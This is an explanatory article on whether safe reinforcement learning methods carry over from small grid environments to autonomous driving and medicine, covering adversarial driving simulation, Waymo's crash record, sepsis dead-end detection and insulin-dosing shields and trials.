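A training method can carry over even if the policies trained with it don't, if it still helps when researchers retrain with it in the new setting. Several studies from 2026 apply ideas from small environments to traffic.

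*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), from March, extends robust adversarial training. Its method, ADV-0, starts from recorded traffic and trains an attacker to control other vehicles while a defender learns to drive. If $J(y)$ is the defender's return when another vehicle follows path $y$, the ideal attacker chooses paths with probability

$$P_{\text{attack}}(y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau},$$

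where a smaller $\tau$ makes the attacker more aggressive. Suppose a normal path is 1,000 times as common as a dangerous cut-in, and the defender's return is 50 points lower after the cut-in. With $\tau = 10$, the attacker still chooses the normal path about seven times as often. With $\tau = 5$, it chooses the cut-in about 22 times as often.

Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical, so ADV-0 compares pairs of candidate paths and trains the attacker to favor the one that gives the defender a lower return. It estimates those returns from the defender's recent driving, so it doesn't have to run the simulator for every candidate. As the defender improves, new comparisons train the attacker on the defender's current weaknesses. Because the attacker learns to lower the defender's total return, it can also find failures other than collisions, such as leaving the road.

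The paper reports better performance in unseen dangerous traffic and proves a lower bound that connects adversarial training to performance on real roads. The proof uses an idealized version of the game. The approach is also limited because, in its formula, a path with zero probability in the traffic model stays at zero however aggressive the attacker becomes.

An attacker may also cause crashes that no driver could prevent. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, restrict it to situations that a perfect driver could survive. Two cars approaching head-on at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, with maximum braking $a_1$ and $a_2$, need a gap of at least

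$$\frac{v_1^2}{2a_1}+\frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}.$$

Two cars approaching head-on at 20 metres per second each, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, need 50 metres between them to stop in time. If the gap is smaller, the method checks whether steering could still prevent the crash. The method raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping unavoidable crashes rare, and further training on its scenarios reduced crashes in simulation. The focus on avoidable crashes matches Christiano's definition of a catastrophe, which excludes unavoidable disasters.

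*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) made training data from ordinary camera recordings. Its program builds an editable 3D copy of a recorded scene, moves another vehicle onto a collision course, and calculates a path that avoids the crash. The program attempted 1,060 dangerous encounters from 53 scenes and found a feasible path for the threatening vehicle in 979. Selection and quality checks reduced these to 188 finished scenarios. The researchers trained two existing driving planners on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes, and set aside 20 others for testing.

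In the first test, each planner proposed a path for a prepared scene, but its choice did not affect what happened next. In the second, the planner drove through 2,000 simulated encounters in a separate benchmark, where each decision changed what it saw afterwards.

| Measure | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference path at 3 seconds | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
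| Proposed paths in collision at 3 seconds | 9.6% | 3.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| Encounters ending in a collision when the planner drove | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD improved greatly on the prepared scenes but crashed almost as often when it drove. SparseDrive moved further from the reference paths, yet its collision rate nearly halved. The researchers suggest that SparseDrive benefited because it chooses from a fixed set of paths, to which they had added evasive ones. Adding those paths without further training raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so the gain depended on the training data. They did not test whether this design difference explains why UniAD improved so little when driving.

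SparseDrive's improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected the version that drove best during training. The retrained planner also did slightly worse on ordinary recordings, where its collision rate at three seconds rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. If both the gain in emergencies and this loss carried over directly to traffic, it would crash more often overall unless at least one situation in about 220 was an emergency. This comparison is rough because it combines two different tests, but it shows why a study should weight gains in rare situations by how often those situations occur.

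*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a safety check during driving, much like a shield. A rule-based program checks each proposed path. If none passes, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, selects another maneuver, such as braking or reversing, and the program checks that too. On Fail2Drive, the system improved three driving models without retraining them and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the car avoided a crash but got stuck, as with cautious shields on small grids. The researchers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, so some of the gain may come from better perception.

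These results support the general ideas of training on rare dangers and checking actions before taking them. They are weaker evidence for any particular algorithm, because the same training data helped one planner far more than another.

### Whether the best method stays the best

How methods rank may change even between two small environments. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, ensembles made agents safer on the lava grid but not significantly safer in CoinRun.

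Fail2Drive gives a more encouraging result, because the order of its seven models mostly held when the routes changed. On the combined score, TransFuser++ rose from third place on the standard routes to first on the changed ones, and the other six models kept their order. Large differences between models often survived the change, although a small lead at the top did not. Both sets of routes use the same simulator, so this does not show that the order would hold on a real road.

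The type of test can also reverse a ranking. After training on the CriticalScenes data, UniAD proposed fewer colliding paths than SparseDrive, but it crashed more than twice as often when driving.

A direct test would be to train the same methods separately on a grid and in a driving simulator, then compare the two rankings. The test should include enough methods that the rankings are unlikely to match by chance. With three methods, the probability of a chance match is one in six; with five, it is one in 120.

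### What small environments leave out

The most obvious omission from toy environments is **perception**. A gridworld agent usually gets the exact position of everything, but a car has to infer this from its sensors. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a wall across the road has a full-size photograph of a road on it. The four strongest models scored almost perfectly on the matched routes but zero in this scenario, and some treated the picture as more road.

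However, driving models can fail even with perfect perception. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 25%, the most of any model. An environment without cameras can therefore expose some of the failures that matter in driving.

The toy environments also leave out the **reactions of other drivers**. A rotten bridge doesn't respond to the agent, and the lead car's actions in the Driving Game don't depend on the car behind. On a real road, leaving a larger gap may encourage another driver to move into it, so a cautious policy can change the danger it faces.

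*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control other road users. Its benchmark, SemanticPlan, adds one to eight characters, each with written instructions, to recorded traffic scenes. It has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types, including people retrieving objects from the road and police officers directing traffic. A vision-language model chooses each character's next action every two seconds, and the simulator turns that action into physically plausible movement.

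Gu and colleagues tested existing planners without training them on the new scenarios. Diffusion Planner made the most progress, scoring 0.935 out of 1, but scored only 0.425 for safety. PDM Hybrid had the best safety score, 0.774. In separate tests, allowing a planner to stop more readily reduced its penalty for breaking scenario rules from 0.561 to 0.146, but also reduced its progress from 0.600 to 0.395.

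The collision tests are less interactive than the design suggests because the simulated people could not react to the car. Simulating them live took about ten times as long, so the researchers saved their movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. The simulated people also moved about twice as fast as people in the original recordings, and they carried out the intended behavior in 89% of the checks.

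**Unlisted dangers** are harder to add because someone has to think of them first. Fail2Drive keeps its new scenarios out of training, but its designers still chose them. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing can never fully cover rare situations.

### What Waymo's record shows

Driverless taxis provide evidence from real roads, but it reflects the whole system, including sensors, maps and operating rules, so we cannot tell from it which training method made the cars safe. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that, across five US metropolitan areas, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

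The two injury figures imply that Waymo had about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With that many events, chance alone would change Waymo's count by only about 15% either way, so the reduction is far too large to be luck. This calculation doesn't test how well the human comparison matches Waymo's routes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Because even one company's reduction varies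 this much between cities, a single simulator score is unlikely to predict it everywhere.

Deaths are much harder to judge. Liu and Feng's 2022 paper gives a human rate of about one fatal event per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, with a 7% chance of having none. By the $3/p$ rule, a car must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate.

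| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even a record without a fatal crash would fall just short, though it would be enough if the true human rate were slightly above the rounded figure of 1.1. The appropriate rate for Waymo's streets may also differ from the national average. Showing an 80% reduction in fatal crashes would take about 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, assuming that fatal crashes have much the same causes as less severe ones.

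The record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's data page compares the cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its results provide little evidence about freeways.

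## Judge whether results carry over to medicine

A gridworld agent can die many times while it learns, but researchers can't experiment with dangerous doses on patients, so they train medical agents on records of past treatment or on simulated patients. Patients also differ in ways that no measurement captures, and harm may appear long after the decision that caused it. Researchers have applied one idea, the dead-end, first to a toy grid and then to hospital records, so comparing the two can show what changes in the move to medicine.

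### Life-Gate

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) starts with a small grid called Life-Gate. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and an episode ends when it reaches a life gate or a death gate. In part of the grid, a drift pushes the agent one cell to the right with probability 0.4, whatever it tries to do. Another part is a dead-end zone, where the agent's choices have no effect and it moves right with probability 0.7 at each step, otherwise staying put, until it reaches a death gate. The agent sees its position but not which cells are dangerous.

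An agent that enters the zone seven cells from a death gate wanders for another ten steps on average, but the action that mattered was the step into the zone. The rotten bridge on the two-route grid is simpler because the penalty immediately follows the mistake.

### Two values and a limit on dangerous treatments

Dead-end discovery learns two values for each state $s$ and treatment $a$. $Q_D(s,a)$ uses a reward of −1 for death and $Q_R(s,a)$ uses a reward of +1 for recovery, each with 0 for everything else. With no discounting, $-Q_D$ is the probability of death and $Q_R$ the probability of recovery if the patient receives treatment $a$ and the best possible care afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values would no longer be probabilities, because certain death ten steps later would count as only about −0.9.

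Fatemi and colleagues split the probability of death into three parts:

$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead-end, $F_D$ is the probability of immediate death, and $M_D$ is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. In a dead-end, $Q_D$ is −1 for every treatment.

The method also limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If the treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. Checking this directly would require a list of all the dead-ends. However, because $M_D$ cannot be negative, a policy $\pi$ always obeys the rule if

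$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If a treatment leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, the policy can therefore choose it at most 20% of the time in that state. This limit is weak for rare catastrophes. If a treatment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a dead-end and is otherwise harmless, the policy may choose it up to 99.9% of the time. On the two-route grid, an agent could obey the rule and still take the short route in 999 episodes out of 1,000.

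To find dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues gave each state two learned values, each taken from the state's best treatment. Exact values would be −1 and 0 in every dead-end, but learned values contain errors, so the team flagged a state if the first value was below −0.7 and the second below 0.7. These thresholds separated the dead-end zone from most of the grid, with errors in a few cells. A looser threshold of −0.2 on the first value could serve as an early warning. The second value would be redundant if the first were exact, but it provides a check when both are estimates.

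### Flags in the records of septic patients

Fatemi and colleagues then applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Of them, 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements for every four-hour period. There were 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two others estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$.

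The hospital thresholds for a red flag were −0.25 and 0.75, so a red flag can mean an estimated 25% chance of death, whereas death is certain in a true dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues caution that red flags are not dead-ends in the mathematical sense. They judged a patient's state by the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the best, because the highest estimates were unreliable.

They report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. This figure is based on the program flagging over 12% of the treatments that these patients received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The program also flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If these rates apply to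 the whole group, the 48-hour flags identified about eight patients who died and five who survived.

Persistent flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, in the hours around each patient's first flag. The two groups looked similar before the flag and diverged afterwards. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, around the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The program rated other available treatments as safer.

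### What records alone can prove

The increase in treatment may have harmed patients, or doctors may have treated them more aggressively because they were getting worse. A helpful drug can look deadly in the records if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. Suppose severe and mild cases are equally common, and a drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. If doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, 36.4% of treated patients die, compared with 9.5% of untreated patients.

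| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in severe cases | 40% | 50% |
| Death rate in mild cases | 4% | 5% |
| Overall death rate | 36.4% | 9.5% |

This problem is called *confounding*. A program can correct for it if the data show how ill each patient is. The sepsis data included standard severity scores, which allow a partial correction, but a doctor at the bedside also notices things that nobody records. Patients with similar measurements can therefore differ in ways the data don't show. Fatemi and colleagues go too far when they argue that the two groups' similarity before the first flag rules out an inherent difference between survivors and non-survivors. The 12% is better read as the share of treatments that the program classified as dangerous than as the share that did harm.

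Records also cannot prove that a patient has reached a dead-end, because the definition covers every possible treatment, including those that no doctor tried. In Life-Gate, the researchers could check each flag against the map, but there is no equivalent way to check which patients were beyond saving.

How death is recorded adds another difficulty. For patients who died, the researchers counted the last entry in the record as death, though that entry sometimes marked when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw care whenever they consider a case hopeless, every such case ends in death, whether or not the doctors were right. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested their method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

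### A risk-sensitive successor

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi replaced the average return with CVaR. They trained networks to learn the whole distribution of returns for each treatment, and added a penalty that stops the networks from being overconfident about treatments missing from the data. They used the records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died.

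The new method warned of danger ten hours earlier on average. It was also better at telling the two groups of patients apart. On a standard score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original method scored 0.66 and the new one averaged 0.79.

CVaR itself probably explains little of this improvement. Each return here is either −1 for death or 0 for survival, so if the probability of death is $p$, the exact CVaR is

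$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

This rescales the risk but keeps treatments in the same order, except that all risks above $\alpha$ become equal. In a test on Life-Gate, Killian and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 10% and an alarm threshold of −0.5, which corresponds to a 5% risk of death. They gave the original method a threshold of −0.15, which corresponds to a 15% risk. The new method raised the alarm about three steps earlier, as expected from a stricter threshold.

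The score from 0.5 to 1 is a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds. Adding only the training penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77, accounting for most of the improvement, so the gain seems to come mainly from better estimates. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

### ICU-Sepsis

Hospital records do not show what would have happened under a different treatment, so researchers sometimes turn them into a simulator. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a small MDP from the records of about 17,000 patients. They grouped similar patient conditions into 716 states and used 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors as the actions. The transition probabilities are the frequencies in the records. Survival earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so the average return is the survival rate.

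| Policy or algorithm | Survival rate | Simulated patients before learning levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.78 | None |
| Estimated policy of the clinicians | 0.78 | None |
| Sarsa | 0.79 | 105,000 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 0.83 | 324,000 |
| Q-learning | 0.84 | 286,000 |
| Deep Q-Network | 0.86 | 242,000 |
| PPO | 0.86 | 387,000 |
| Best possible policy | 0.88 | Computed directly |

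The task is small but hard for standard algorithms. Four of the five tested needed more than 200,000 simulated patients, and Sarsa barely improved on random treatment.

Random treatment does as well as the clinicians because the MDP includes a treatment in a given state only if doctors had used it there more than twenty times. If an agent picks any other treatment, the simulator uses the average result of the included ones. The agent therefore cannot do anything that doctors rarely did, which removes most reckless choices but also the rare dangerous treatments that a study of catastrophes would need. Death is not rare in ICU-Sepsis either, at more than 20%, so the benchmark is useful for comparing how well algorithms learn but not for testing how they handle rare events.

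The best policy's ten-point advantage over the clinicians does not mean that doctors could save ten more patients in every hundred. Some treatments have only 21 recorded uses in a state. With so few patients, chance typically moves an observed survival rate by about 9 percentage points, and the best policy favors treatments whose rates happened to be high. The records are also confounded. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real patients from the environment, partly because the best policy may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can cause harm.

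The length of follow-up matters too. Choudhary and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days, and about 23% of their patients died. Fatemi and colleagues used the same database but counted deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, and fewer than 10% died. The two studies selected patients somewhat differently, but a treatment that kills after a month would look safe in the study with the shorter follow-up.

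### Insulin doses for simulated patients

Diabetes simulators use equations for how the body absorbs food and responds to insulin, so an agent can try dangerous doses without hurting anyone. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can quickly become dangerous. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over time.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to choose insulin doses after meals for adults with type 1 diabetes. The agents optimized CVaR for the worst 25% of outcomes. To learn quickly, they were optimistic about doses they had seldom tried. After $n$ tries of a dose, the method moves a share $c/\sqrt{n}$ of the estimated probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. If $c$ is 1, the share is 10% after 100 tries and 1% after 10,000. The comparison agents also optimized CVaR but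 explored by choosing some doses at random.

The table shows the percentage of episodes during learning in which the patient had severely low or high glucose.

| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The new method roughly halved the number of severe episodes. Both groups of agents optimized CVaR, so the experiment shows the benefit of faster learning, not of optimizing CVaR. Keramati and colleagues chose the method's settings on a different simulated adult, so the training method carried over to new patients. However, each agent still learned from scratch on its own patient, which would not be safe with a real person. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

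### Safety lost on unseen patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether agents that are safe for one patient remain safe for others. Its simulator covers three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. The researchers trained agents for children, adolescents and adults with each condition, using eight algorithms for constrained MDPs, for 72 combinations in all.

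Each agent trained on one simulated patient in one-day episodes. It then recommended doses and meals for unseen patients over seven days, with no further learning. The unseen patients differed in how they absorbed and responded to insulin, and the agent could not observe these differences directly.

The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The last three columns show how many percentage points a shield added to this measure for unseen patients.

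| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
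| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Without the shield, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had controlled glucose so badly in training that its performance had little room to fall. Training on one patient is a severe test, much like training on a single lava map, and the study does not show how much the loss would shrink with more training patients.

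### What the shield did

The shield of Kwon and colleagues uses a network to forecast glucose for each of the agent's most likely choices. The network adapts to each patient by using that person's recent history. The shield's response depends on the current glucose level:

- **Below 60:** it gives the patient carbohydrates and blocks insulin.
- **From 60 to 80:** it leaves the decision to the agent, because small forecasting errors in this range had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.
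- **80 or above:** it makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 or rises too high.

The largest gains, 13 to 14 points for the strong baselines CPO and PPO-Lag, occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump. These gains brought CPO to 95% time in range and PPO-Lag to 93%. For the other two conditions, these algorithms gained between 4 and 8 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1, but all eight results average 4.5. Excluding CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse, raises the average to about 6.1.

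The shield helped PCPO little because it can only adjust the probabilities of the agent's own proposals. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better for CUP and PCPO, but it often harmed the stronger agents. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, which triggered extra food and made glucose rise again.

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the forecasting shield also made glucose less stable for three algorithms. The standard deviation of glucose, as a percentage of the mean, rose by 4.4 percentage points with PPO-Lag, 5.0 with RCPO and 5.5 with TRPO-Lag. Time in range rose by less than 1 point for RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Reporting only time in range would have hidden this drawback.

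Time in range is also an average, and one percent of a week is about 1.7 hours, long enough for a dangerous episode of hypoglycemia. Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low glucose. If the forecast is no more than 10 too high with probability at least $1-\alpha$, any action that passes the shield's check keeps glucose at 70 or above for the forecast period with at least that probability. If $\alpha$ is 1%, each forecast covers two hours and errors are independent, the guarantee would still allow low glucose in 57% of weeks. It also doesn't cover actions that fail the check, which the shield makes less likely but does not forbid.

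The forecasts depend on recent history, so an unannounced meal or sudden stress can invalidate them. To study rare events, a designer could add an unannounced meal to one episode in 1,000.

### Trials with real patients

At least one reinforcement learning system for insulin dosing has been used with hospital patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 patients. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond, and the other learns which doses to give by practising on those predictions. The second part also learns to imitate doctors, which keeps its doses within their usual range.

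The system recommended doses for 16 patients over five days, and doctors accepted 90% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from regular meals and close attention in hospital. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe hypoglycemia could also be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

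*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomized trial, by several of the same researchers, of what appears to be a version of the same system. The trial assigned 75 hospital patients to the system and 74 to senior doctors for five days. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, so the system met the researchers' preset standard of being no more than 6 points worse than the doctors.

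The researchers chose the number of patients to compare time in range, not to detect rare harm. Neither group had a severe episode of hypoglycemia, but with 75 patients the true rate could still be 3.9%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom the risks may differ. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and accepted 752 of 760, so the results describe the system under supervision. The eight rejected doses could have been the most harmful, just as a gridworld agent can avoid catastrophes only because a blocker stops its dangerous actions.

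*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials of AI for insulin dosing, including the one by Ying and colleagues. The systems varied widely, and not all used reinforcement learning. None of the trials found an increase in severe hypoglycemia, and the review concludes that such systems are safe. The trials were too small and short to support that conclusion for rare harms. One had six participants, who used the system for a week.

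Comparing rates of rare harm under the system and under doctors would take far more patients than the $3/p$ rule requires for an upper limit on one rate. If severe episodes affected 1 in 1,000 patients treated by doctors and 2 in 1,000 treated by the system, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
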